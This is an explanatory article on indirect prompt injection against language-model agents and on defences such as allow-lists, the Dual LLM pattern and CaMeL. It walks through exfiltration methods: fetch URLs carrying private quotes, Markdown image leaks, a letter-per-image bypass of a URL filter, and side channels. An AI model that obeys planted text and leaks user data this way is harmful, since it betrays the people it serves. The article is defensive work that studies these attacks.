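# Isolating language models from hostile content: read-only fetching, gated pipelines and tests of output channels

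## How text that a model reads can take control of it

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. NIST, the US standards institute, also calls it "agent hijacking". The attacker writes instructions into a web page, an email or a file and waits for a model to read them on someone else's behalf. If the attack works, the model follows those instructions as if its user had given them. The attacker needs no access to the victim's computer or account. The harm depends on what the software around the model can do, from writing an odd reply in a chatbot to forwarding email in an assistant connected to a mailbox.

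Model makers have made the attack much less likely to succeed but have not eliminated it. Some engineers therefore assume the model will sometimes be fooled, and build the surrounding system so that a fooled model can do little harm.

### One stream of text

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. It adds a token to the sequence and repeats. Instructions and other text share this one sequence, which contains everything the model works from: the service operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the earlier conversation, any page or email that the software has fetched, and, in many recent models, written-out reasoning.

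Developers mark which parts of a model's input come from the system prompt, the user and tools. Early users typed "User:" and "Assistant:" into their prompts so that the model would answer a question instead of continuing with more questions. Model makers later replaced these words with special markers that their software inserts and users cannot control. They also trained models to give the system prompt priority over the user, and the user priority over anything a tool returns. The marker on a fetched web page means that the model should use the text but not obey it. But the marker is only more tokens in the same sequence, and nothing outside the model enforces it.

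Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the markers matter. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each kind of marker and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the marker's effect. They then relabelled real user messages as tool output. On four models, the classifier still scored the messages as 76 to 88% "user" and at most 20% "tool", which shows that the way the text sounded outweighed its label.

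In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the planted command succeeded 2% of the time when the model's internal representation of it was least like that of user text, and 70% of the time when it was most like it. The four models tested had 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest commercial models. Ye and colleagues conclude that today's models resist attacks mostly by recognising ones similar to those in their training, which would explain why a new phrasing can succeed where an old one fails.

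### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalls naming prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases, because both mix trusted and untrusted text. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. A badly written website takes the surname that a visitor types into a form and pastes it into a line of SQL. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can end the line early and add a command, which the database then runs.

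Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program first sends the database a query with an empty slot in it. The database parses the query, which settles what the query will do, and only then puts the surname in the slot. The database treats whatever the visitor typed as a value to look up, never as a command, so nobody has to judge whether the text looks malicious. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, summarise the history of repairs for SQL injection and similar old attacks as "detection lost and structure won". One of those attacks is cross-site scripting, where a visitor's text runs as code in other people's browsers.

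Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell commands from values. Natural language has no such grammar. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV. If the CV contains a hidden line asking the model to approve the candidate, the recruiter's request and the hidden line are both plain English, and the model processes both by predicting the next token. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the computer security term "confused deputy", which means a privileged program tricked into acting for someone who lacks its privileges.

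A further difficulty would remain even if models read their labels perfectly. A database never needs to execute a surname as a command, but people often want a model to act on what it reads, such as the set-up steps in a manual or a company's ordering procedure. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes this flexibility as what the attack exploits. A rule that fetched text may never influence an action would stop the attack, but it would also prevent much of the work people want done. In their survey, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that many defences look effective on existing tests because they suppress what the agent reads, but then fail on tasks that depend on it.

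### Agents and the three conditions for theft

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as web search, email or a code runner, which it can call by itself. It works in a loop. The model writes a tool call, which is text containing the tool's name and some parameters. An ordinary program carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. So the model can only request that a page be opened or a message sent, and the program determines whether that happens.

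Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that users could be the victims of prompt injection, which people had at first thought of as something users did to a chatbot by typing at it. They hid text from human visitors on a web page, and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the browser, acted on it. Such text could also arrive in an email, a code library or a snippet that the user copies from a website and pastes into the chat. They also described an attack, then mostly a forecast, in which a personal assistant follows instructions in an email to look through its owner's data and mail it out.

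The forecast held up. By June 2025 Willison could list data-theft flaws of this kind in ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack, GitHub Copilot Chat and about ten other products. Willison also identified what they had in common, and called it the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can steal data through an agent when the agent has

- access to private data,
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text, images or files that someone other than the user or the operator may have written, and
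- a way to send data out.

The theft fails if any one of these three conditions is missing, because the attacker then has nothing to steal, no way to give the model orders or no way to collect the data. A user can unknowingly meet all three by connecting two tools that are harmless separately. A mailbox with permission to send meets them by itself, since it holds private messages and anyone can write to it.

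An agent can send private data to an attacker (exfiltration) without sending an email or uploading a file. Every request for a web page or an image contains an address, and the address can contain data, which the receiving server can log. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app that made the app load an invisible image whose address held the user's conversation. Vendors have mostly responded to such reports by blocking the particular route used. Willison considers the ability to send data out generally the easiest of the three conditions to remove without making the agent much less useful.

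### An example: three suppliers and a mailbox

Suppose the owner of a café asks an assistant to compare three coffee suppliers, A, B and C, using their websites and the owner's mailbox. A and B have already emailed confidential quotes. The assistant can fetch web pages, and it can search, send and delete mail. Someone has planted instructions on C's website. That person could be C or a stranger who posted a customer review there.

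1. The software places the operator's instructions and the owner's request in the model's sequence. Nothing in it is hostile yet.
2. The model calls the fetch tool for A's and B's websites and searches the mailbox for quotes. The program adds the results, so the sequence now holds private data.
3. The model calls the fetch tool for C's website. A human visitor would see a price list. The text that reaches the model has an extra paragraph, which presents itself as a step in the comparison and asks for a visit to another address with the rival quotes attached to it.
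4. The model computes its next tokens from all of this together. If the planted paragraph prevails, the model writes a fetch call with A's and B's quotes inside the address. In form, the call is just like the earlier ones.
5. The program sends the request. The attacker's server returns a harmless page and logs the address, quotes included.
6. The model finishes the comparison. The owner receives a normal-looking table.

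Abi Raghuram demonstrated nearly this chain on a real product in September 2025, according to Willison. A PDF with white text on a white background could make the agent in Notion, a workplace notes service, read a client list, join the entries into a web address and pass that address to the search tool.

Hiding a paragraph, as in step 3, takes no special skill. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a fake council page about bin collections with six planted instructions, five of them hidden from human readers. The software that turned the page into text dropped two of the six, a comment in the page's code and an image description. The other four, including white-on-white lettering, reached the model as ordinary text because such software keeps the words and ignores the styling that hides them. Step 6 is realistic too. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*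 (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made over 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models without the user noticing. Every model was hijacked at least some of the time.

Model makers have concentrated on step 4, with real success. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the chance of a successful attack on Claude Opus 5 as 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. Within 15 attempts, the chance is 5.5% for its predecessor and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts on its coding agent succeeded. Willison wants more independent confirmation, however, and doubts that the safeguard could catch a malicious software package disguised as a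 routine installation step.

The success rate of these attacks varies widely between models. In December 2026 iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gave results from the security firm Gray Swan, whose testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Even low rates are hard to rely on, because if 10,000 assistants read C's page and 0.2% of them comply, the attacker gains access to 20 mailboxes.

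A designer who does not want to depend on step 4 can intervene in three places.

The system can restrict what the model reads by limiting which pages it receives, removing text that a person would not see, or running a filter that tries to recognise attacks. Attackers who know the filter can often get past it by rewording their attacks. In the café owner's case, blocking C's website would withhold a page that the owner asked for.

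David C passes on a rule from an online discussion that Willison took part in: when a model processes a party's information, its privileges drop to that party's. Supplier C has no right to search the owner's mailbox, so a model that has read C's page should have no right to do so either. One way to arrange this is to split the work between a model that reads and a model that acts. But the comparison needs both the page and the mail, so something has to bring them together safely.

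The program that carries out tool calls can restrict what goes out by refusing addresses that the model composed, declining to load images, or holding outgoing mail until the owner approves it. Fixed rules like the first two are ordinary code, so no wording on C's page can change what they permit.

### Theft, unwanted actions and false answers

The attacker in the example wanted the quotes, but could have used the same paragraph on C's page to ask the assistant to delete B's email or send C an order. The three conditions for theft do not cover these unwanted actions, since deleting an email requires no route to the attacker. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Unwanted actions and theft can overlap, since making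 a private folder public also gives the data away.

The paragraph could also have asked for something that involves no tool, such as a table in which C comes out cheapest. Similarly, one of the lines planted on Saxton's council page asked the model to tell its user that the subscription was free, although the page gave the price as £52. Greshake and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that search assistants could hide sources or summarise them wrongly on an attacker's orders while sounding as confident as usual. Researchers have studied data theft less than its prominence might suggest. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 30 dealt with attacks on integrity, which include both hijacked actions and falsified results, and only four with attacks on confidentiality.

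No single barrier deals with all of this. If the program refuses every address that could carry data out, the quotes stay private, but the assistant may still delete B's email and recommend C. In a help page that Willison quotes, OpenAI warns that planted text could still affect the accuracy of a response in Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outbound requests. Taking the tools away from the model that reads C's page protects the mailbox, but that model still supplies the table's description of C.

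False answers are the hardest of the three to prevent by design, because they arrive through the same channel as the answers the owner wants. Stripping hidden text from the page would help, but C can also publish a false price in visible text, with no instruction attached. That price could also mislead a person reading the website. An owner who sees only the finished table is at somewhat greater risk, because they can't notice that the page looks odd, and would do well to confirm C's price before ordering.

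## 2021 to 2023: a browser that could only read, and the first leaks through images

In 2021 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to look up answers on the live web and quote its sources. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes the browser built for the model. It was an early read-only fetcher, a tool that retrieves pages for a model but cannot submit forms, log in or change anything.

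### WebGPT's browser

At each step, the software gave the model a written summary containing the user's question, part of the current page's text and a record of past actions. The model replied with one command, the software carried it out, and the next summary replaced the last. The model had no other memory of what it had done. It could

- search the web through Microsoft's Bing, with a query in its own words,
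- follow a link on the current page,
- find a phrase on the page, scroll, or go back to the previous page,
- quote a passage for use as a reference, or
- stop browsing and either write the answer or skip the question.

The software ignored anything else the model wrote. It numbered the links on each page, and the model picked one by its number. The model had no command for typing in a web address. The software also replaced every picture with its written description, so the model worked from text alone.

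The browser was still useful despite these limits. Human judges preferred the best model's answers 56% of the time over answers written by contractors, who used the same browser and almost the same commands. But the judges were comparing the quality of answers, and the tests did not include pages written to hijack the model.

### What the safety argument covered

Nakano and colleagues briefly discussed the risks of live web access. The term "prompt injection" did not exist yet, and their concern was what the model might do by itself. Part of the training rewarded answers that people found well supported. If the model could fill in forms, they wrote, it might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and the training would then reinforce this behavior. They considered the risk from such side effects very low, because the model could only send queries to Bing and follow links that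 already existed on the web. They expected this argument to weaken as models improved, and wanted the burden of proof for web access to rise as it did.

This argument is sound for changes to websites. Retrieving a page normally leaves the site as it was, except on badly built sites where opening an address triggers an action. But the discussion does not cover data sent out in the requested address itself. This omission hardly mattered in 2021. WebGPT read untrusted content and had a narrow way to send information out, but it had no mailbox or files, so the user's question was almost the only private information it could have given away.

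In March 2023, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* introduced a browsing tool for ChatGPT and named WebGPT among its inspirations. The tool could make only GET requests, which browsers use to retrieve pages, so it could not submit forms. OpenAI wrote that this "reduces (but does not eliminate)" certain risks. One remaining risk is that the address in a GET request can carry data out. Such leaks could do more harm in a chatbot with a browser, because ChatGPT's users had begun typing and pasting all sorts of private material into their conversations.

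### How a picture in a reply becomes a leak

The leaks that researchers found that spring did not depend on the browsing tool. They went through the chat window.

A chatbot writes its replies in Markdown, a notation that adds formatting marks to plain text. Asterisks around a word make it bold, for instance, and another mark makes the chat window display a picture from a given address. The user's browser requests that picture as soon as the reply appears, without waiting for a click.

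A tricked model can therefore leak data just by writing text. It writes the markup for an image whose address points to the attacker's server and includes private data. When the browser requests the image, the data is recorded in the server's log, where the attacker can read it. The server can return a one-pixel image so the user sees nothing unusual. According to Microsoft (2025), the attacker can also have the data encoded and placed in several parts of the address, including the server's name. An ordinary link can leak data in the same way, but only if the user clicks on it.

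If the café owner's assistant used a browser like WebGPT's, the model could no longer write a fetch call with A's and B's quotes in the address, as it did in step 4. The planted paragraph on C's website could instead contain an instruction to add a small logo under the finished table, with an image address that includes the two quotes. The model would add the logo by writing a line of text, without calling a tool, so the program that checks tool calls would have no call to block. The owner's browser would then send the quotes when it requested the logo to display with the table.

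The chat window is thus an output channel, a route by which information leaves the system, although its designers built it only to show text and pictures to the user. Restricting the fetch tool does not close this route.

### The reports to Microsoft and OpenAI

Roman Samoilenko found the leak in ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. In Samoilenko's version, a website added hidden instructions to any text a visitor copied from it, and the visitor unknowingly pasted them into ChatGPT (Willison, 2023). Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, independently found the same flaw a few days later and reported it to Microsoft on 8 April and to OpenAI on 9 April.

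In Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, text on the web page the user had open gave the attacker control of the conversation, as in the attack by Greshake and colleagues. The image that leaked the data appeared only after two further exchanges with the user, which showed that this control lasted beyond the first reply. Rehberger's server received an encoded summary of the page and the conversation, along with a secret from elsewhere on the page. An attacker could place such text in a comment or an advertisement on a page they did not own.

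Rehberger's *ChatGPT Plugins* (2023) demonstrated the leak in ChatGPT with a third-party plugin that fetched web pages. Text on a hostile page made ChatGPT display an image, and loading the image sent out something the user had typed earlier in the conversation. The plugin itself had only read the page. In a variant, the planted text made ChatGPT call a second plugin, from the travel company Expedia, and search for flights. Rehberger thought it unclear why plugins should have access to the entire conversation, and suggested that they work in isolation from it.

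Microsoft acknowledged the problem and began working on a fix. OpenAI told Rehberger that displaying images was a feature and that it planned no change. Anthropic fixed the same flaw in Claude while ChatGPT still had it, according to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*.

### Microsoft's repair: a list that the browser enforces

Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* (2026) dates Microsoft's fix to May 2023. According to Rehberger's original post, Microsoft told him about the fix on 15 June, so it may have been in place for some weeks by then.

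Microsoft used a Content-Security-Policy header, which is a line of information that a web server sends to the browser along with a page. This header contains allow-lists, which name the permitted sources and exclude all others. A site can set separate lists for scripts, fonts, images and other content. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026) specifies that the browser checks an image's address against the list before it requests the image. If the address does not match, the browser sends no request, so the attacker's server has nothing to log.

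When Rehberger tried the old attacks again, they failed. The header allowed images from only four addresses, all belonging to Bing, which Bing Chat needed to do things like show users the pictures it generated. Rehberger could inspect only the header, and acknowledged that Microsoft might have made other changes too.

The fix works no matter how thoroughly the attacker has manipulated the model. Bing Chat could still write the markup for an image with the secret in its URL, but the browser would not load the image. Microsoft calls this kind of defence deterministic because its design guarantees that a particular attack fails. It contrasts this with probabilistic defences, such as filters meant to detect hostile text, which only make an attack less likely to succeed.

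The guarantee is narrow, however. A rule about images does not stop a user from clicking on a link, and Microsoft says it took separate steps against certain untrusted links. Only the user's browser enforces the header, so it does not affect requests from the service's own servers, where a fetch tool often runs. Even in the browser, W3C gives the example of a policy that forbids all images, scripts and fonts but sets no default for everything else. The page can still leak data through prefetching, where the browser loads something in advance in case the user wants it. The list must also exclude any address through which an attacker could collect data, and several later products failed to do this.

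### OpenAI's repair: asking a server about each picture

ChatGPT kept leaking conversations until December 2023. The day before OpenAI's fix appeared, Rehberger demonstrated the leak live on a consenting user, and the user's conversation still reached his server.

Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes a new check that the ChatGPT web app ran before loading a picture in a reply. The app sent the picture's address to an OpenAI service named "url_safe". If the service flagged the address as unsafe, the app did not load the picture, so it sent no request to the attacker's server.

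This approach let ChatGPT keep showing images from the wider web, which a short list like Bing's would have prevented. It also gave OpenAI a central record in which it could look for attacks. But while anyone can read a Content-Security-Policy header to see what it permits, OpenAI did not publish the criteria behind url_safe. One of Rehberger's guesses was that the service checked whether the image was already in Bing's index. He hoped the judge was not simply another language model. Some images from arbitrary websites still got through.

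The check was also missing from the iPhone app. Because the app on the user's device called url_safe, OpenAI had to add the check to every app separately. Rehberger recommended moving it to OpenAI's servers, where it would protect all the apps. He guessed that OpenAI had avoided this so that replies could appear on the screen as the model wrote them. He later noted that the Mac app lacked the check as well.

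Willison (2023) called the fix "half-baked" and would have preferred OpenAI to block all images from outside domains. He expected attackers to get data past the check by hiding it in file names or the server's name.

### One address per letter

Rehberger had already found a way past the check. He put 36 pictures on his own server, one for each letter and digit, each at a fixed address. To leak a word, the model displays the pictures for the word's letters in order. All the addresses exist before the attack begins, and no single one contains private data. The attacker recovers the word from the server's log, which lists the browser's requests in order.

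Nine of the 36 addresses passed url_safe. Rehberger could not tell why the address for "a" passed while the one for "d" did not. Those nine were enough to send out the word "hi" in two requests.

This was a slow way to steal data, and a row of pictures in a reply is easier to notice than a single pixel. Browsers also make the attacker's log less reliable, because they reuse pictures they have already loaded and their requests can arrive out of order. If supplier B had quoted 880, the owner's browser might request the picture for "8" only once, and the log would show an 8 and a 0 in either order. Rehberger suggested that OpenAI limit each reply to one picture or a handful. That would reduce the leak but not stop it, since the attacker learns something even from one picture chosen from 36.

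The method also works against rules that forbid the model to compose addresses. WebGPT's model could follow only existing links, but if it had held private data, an attacker's page with 36 numbered links, each standing for a letter or digit, would have let it spell that data out. In July 2026 Willison described a letter-by-letter attack of this kind that had worked against the web-fetching tool in Anthropic's Claude.

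## 2023 to early 2025: separating the model that reads from the model that acts

The fixes that Microsoft and OpenAI made in 2023 closed one route for leaking data from the chat window, through images. They did not protect assistants that can delete mail or place orders, because those actions go through tools and don't require an image. In April 2023, the month Rehberger reported the image leak, Willison (2023) proposed a design for such assistants in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The design assumes that any model that reads untrusted content may come under an attacker's control at any moment.

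The best safeguard available at the time was to ask the user before each risky action. Willison expected this to fail, because people who see many approval requests learn to click "OK" without reading them. He concluded instead that a model can safely do very little after reading hostile text. It must not call any tool that an attacker could abuse. If it might also see private data, it must not produce links or images that lead to unapproved addresses. Those rules exclude most of what people want from an assistant, unless a second model takes the actions.

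### Two models and a controller

In Willison's design, a privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and calls the tools. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content and has no tools. The two never exchange text directly. Ordinary code, which Willison calls the controller, runs the tool calls, stores each result under a variable name and passes only the name to the privileged model.

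To summarise the user's latest email, the privileged model first writes a call that fetches it. The controller runs the call and stores the email as `VAR1`. The privileged model then writes a request to summarise `VAR1`. The controller replaces the name with the email's text, sends the request to the quarantined model and stores the reply as `VAR2`. It sends the privileged model only a notice that the summary is ready. The privileged model then writes an instruction to display `VAR2`, and the controller shows the summary to the user without passing it to the privileged model.

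The summary has to stay hidden from the privileged model because a hijacked quarantined model could copy the planted instructions into it. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model only has to sort a text into one of a few fixed categories, because the controller can check that the reply is exactly one of the category names before passing it to the privileged model.

The café owner's comparison would run like this:

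1. The owner's request names the three suppliers and gives their web addresses. The controller passes it to the privileged model, which has read no untrusted content.
2. The privileged model writes calls to fetch the websites and to search the mailbox for quotes. The controller runs them and stores the results as `PAGE_A`, `PAGE_B`, `PAGE_C`, `QUOTE_A` and `QUOTE_B`.
3. The privileged model asks for a table made from those five variables. The controller fills in their contents and sends everything to the quarantined model, which now reads the planted paragraph on C's website.
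4. The quarantined model may obey the paragraph and write a fetch call with the quotes inside the address. The controller never runs anything that the quarantined model writes, so it stores this text as `TABLE` like any other reply.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to display `TABLE`, and the owner sees a peculiar table.

The quotes stay private only if the controller also displays the table safely. The quarantined model read the quotes and the planted paragraph together, so it could have written an image address containing the quotes. Willison therefore wanted allow-lists for links and images in any assistant of this kind.

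He was blunt about his proposal's weaknesses and called it "pretty bad". It makes software harder to build, and any feature added later that passes untrusted text to the privileged model would undo all the protection. The design also treats whatever the user types as trusted, so if the user pastes in text copied from a hostile website, as in Samoilenko's attack on ChatGPT, the privileged model reads it as part of the request. The quarantined model can also still write to the user, so an attacker could use it to try to persuade the user to copy a scrambled passage into a form on the attacker's website.

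### The altered address

Researchers at Google DeepMind found another flaw two years later. Willison (2025) recounts their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document that he requested at a meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address. The privileged model plans the right steps without seeing the notes, but the quarantined model has to find the address in them. Text planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return an attacker's address, and the controller then sends the document there.

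Suppose the café owner also asks the system to email the table to their accountant, Dana, whose address is somewhere in their mailbox. The privileged model plans to search the mailbox, get Dana's address from the quarantined model, and email the table to that address. Since anyone can write to the mailbox, an attacker can send an email saying that Dana has a new address, and the quarantined model may well return it. The plan then runs exactly as the privileged model wrote it, but A's and B's quotes go to the attacker. A filter trained to recognise commands wouldn't catch the email, because it needs to contain only a false statement.

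*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) uses two terms from computer security: control flow, the choice and order of tool calls, and data flow, the movement of values into those calls. Willison's design protects the control flow, since planted text cannot add a call to the plan, but leaves the data flow open, because planted text can still change the values that go into a planned call.

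Several systems from 2024 isolated parts of an assistant, tracked untrusted data, or did both. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that IsolateGPT gave each application connected to an assistant its own isolated environment, which limits how far data can travel between applications. Another system, f-secure, kept untrusted text out of the planning step and attached labels to data. Such labels spread quickly. If a model reads ten trusted documents and one untrusted page, a cautious system marks the whole answer as untrusted. A third project, permissive information-flow analysis, tried to keep only the labels of the inputs that had influenced the answer.

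### CaMeL: a program written before anything is read

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a March 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, describes CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), a system that protects both flows. CaMeL keeps Willison's two models but replaces the controller with a much stricter one.

The privileged model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. From these it writes a complete program in a cut-down version of Python before the system reads any untrusted content. The researchers chose Python because current models write it well. The program fixes the control flow. Peters-Gill and colleagues explain that untrusted data can decide which branch runs where the privileged model wrote an "if" statement, but cannot add new branches.

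CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter. The interpreter breaks the program down into elementary operations and performs them one by one, so every assignment and tool call passes through it. Unlike an ordinary Python interpreter, it records where every value came from.

When the program needs information from an untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model and specifies the form of the answer, such as a number or an email address. A field that accepts only a number cannot carry a planted paragraph, but the planted text can still make the number wrong.

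CaMeL attaches a provenance label, which it calls a capability, to each value. The label lists the value's sources and who may read it, and it follows the data through the program. If the quarantined model extracts an address from an email, the address inherits the email's label. A table built from three sources carries the labels of all three.

Each tool has a policy, a short piece of ordinary code that checks the labels on all of a call's inputs before the call runs. The system then proceeds, refuses or asks the user. In Willison's example, reading the last email is always permitted, but sending a message is permitted only if the recipient is trusted. Policies like these stop the theft of Bob's document because the planted address has a label showing that it came from the meeting notes, and no wording in the notes can change that label.

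Willison points out that extracting a date or a price is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. This benefits privacy because the company that hosts the large privileged model then receives the user's request but none of the user's emails.

### The supplier comparison as a program

To keep the program short, suppose that A's and B's prices come from their emails and only C's comes from a website. The privileged model might write this:

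```
page_c = fetch(site_c)
mail_a = search_mail("quote", sender=supplier_a)
mail_b = search_mail("quote", sender=supplier_b)

price_a = ask_quarantined("price per kilo", mail_a, type=Number)
price_b = ask_quarantined("price per kilo", mail_b, type=Number)
price_c = ask_quarantined("price per kilo", page_c, type=Number)

table = make_table(A=price_a, B=price_b, C=price_c)
show_owner(table)                      # ALLOWED

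found = search_mail("Dana's email address")
dana  = ask_quarantined("Dana's address", found, type=EmailAddress)
send_email(to=dana, body=table)        # REFUSED
```

The paragraph on C's website enters the system in the first line of the program. It reaches a model only once, in the call that extracts C's price. That call contains only C's page, so the quarantined model has no quotes to leak, and the interpreter accepts only a number in return. The program does not contain the fetch call that the attacker wanted.

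The interpreter lets the program show the table to the owner, who may read everything in it. If the policy allows private data to go only to addresses that the owner typed or saved in an address book, the interpreter blocks the call on the last line. The label on `table` lists A's and B's confidential emails among its sources and names the owner as the only permitted reader. The label on `dana` shows that the address came from the mailbox, which strangers can write to.

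The interpreter refuses to send the message whether or not anyone has attacked, because Dana's real address and the attacker's false one would carry the same label and it cannot tell them apart. If the owner had typed Dana's address into the request, the message would have gone out without needing approval. A less rigid policy would show the address to the owner and ask for approval, but this brings back the problem Willison wanted to avoid in 2023, that users click through approval requests without checking them. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this "user fatigue" and the burden of writing and maintaining policies.

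### AgentDojo and the price of the checks

The CaMeL paper tests its system on AgentDojo, which has become the field's standard benchmark for agents. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four settings with invented data: an office suite with email, calendar and files; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and an online bank. It includes 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as forwarding a security code to a stranger. The benchmark pairs each task with every attacker goal in the same setting, so the office suite's 40 tasks and 6 goals give 240 combinations, and the four settings together give 629.

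In each of these security cases, the planted text is somewhere an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as an email or a web page. When the agent finishes, ordinary code inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. The researchers decided against using a language model as the judge, because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

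The AgentDojo paper tests a very simple kind of separation. Before reading anything, the model selects the tools it will need, and the software disables the others. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, this lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%. It works well when the user's task only involves reading and the attack involves sending. But in 17% of cases, the tools needed for the task are also sufficient for the attack. The message to Dana is a case like this because the assistant needs the mail tool. CaMeL's labels are meant to deal with such cases.

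CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for the same agent without a defence, and none of the attacks it is meant to stop succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues report that these figures come from tests of OpenAI's o3 under attack, and that CaMeL used 2.82 times the usual input tokens and 2.73 times the usual output tokens.

The loss was much larger with an older model. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compare CaMeL's published results for GPT-4o with their own measurements of an undefended agent:

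| Model and setting | CaMeL | No defence |
|---|---|---|
| o3, under attack | 77% | 84% |
| GPT-4o, no attack | 53.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o, under attack | 54.5% | 50.0% |

The GPT-4o rows combine two research groups' runs, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so small differences mean little. CaMeL scored almost 30 percentage points lower than the undefended agent when there were no attacks. Attacks left CaMeL's score about the same, but the undefended agent lost about two-fifths of its score and carried out the attacker's goal in 58% of cases. CaMeL's effect on an agent's usefulness therefore depends on how often the agent encounters hostile text, which is rare for most users.

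Bhagwatkar and colleagues repeat the two token ratios for the median task, but the counts they print for GPT-4o give about 1.8 times the input tokens and 2.2 times the output tokens. For the average task, they give 3.6 and 6.1 times. A minority of tasks must use far more tokens than the rest to pull the average so far above the median.

Peters-Gill and colleagues expect the loss of usefulness to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The difference between GPT-4o and o3 fits this expectation, as do the results of *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten defences on five models. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models. The five included GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are cheaper models and not their makers' best.

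However, better planning cannot recover the usefulness that CaMeL loses to its policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A likely reason is that many banking tasks resemble the message to Dana. To pay a bill stored in a file, the agent must take the amount and the account number from that file, which is untrusted. A strict policy has to stop such a payment even when the bill is real. A score for CaMeL is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which policies were active. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their experiments with none, partly because any selection would have been arbitrary.

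In a company, somebody also has to write the policies. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, expect an organisation with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They propose a basic check for low-risk actions, such as listing calendar events, and full checks for actions that are irreversible or visible outside the company. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is still uneasy about any system that expects ordinary users to think about security policies. FIDES and Progent, two systems published within about two months of CaMeL, made different choices about what to label and who writes the rules.

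### Leaks through what the program does

A policy checks the values that go into a tool call, but it may not account for what an outsider can learn from the call taking place. The CaMeL paper demonstrated two side channels against its own system and discussed a third, according to Narisetty and colleagues, and concluded that CaMeL "is vulnerable to side-channel attacks".

The first works through a condition or a loop that depends on private data. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to look at C's special offers only if A's quote is above £900. The program contains an "if" followed by a call that fetches C's offers page. The address comes from the owner and contains nothing private, but C's server records whether the visit took place. If C knows or guesses what the owner asked for, it learns whether its rival A quoted more than £900. A loop can reveal more. Tallam and Miller give the example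 of a program that sends one harmless request for each unit of a secret number, so anyone who counts the requests learns the number.

CaMeL partly addresses this. Its interpreter can treat a call inside an "if" as though the call contained the data in the condition, and refuse it for that reason, though Garby and colleagues later found cases that this rule misses.

The second side channel uses errors, and here planted text can cause the leak by itself. For example, a program might give the quarantined model C's page and A's quote together, ask for a comparison, and then fetch C's delivery terms. Text on C's page could make the quarantined model return an unusable answer if A's quote is below £900 and a usable one otherwise. An unusable answer causes an error that stops the program before it fetches the delivery terms, so C's server receives one visit if the quote is below £900 and two if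 it isn't.

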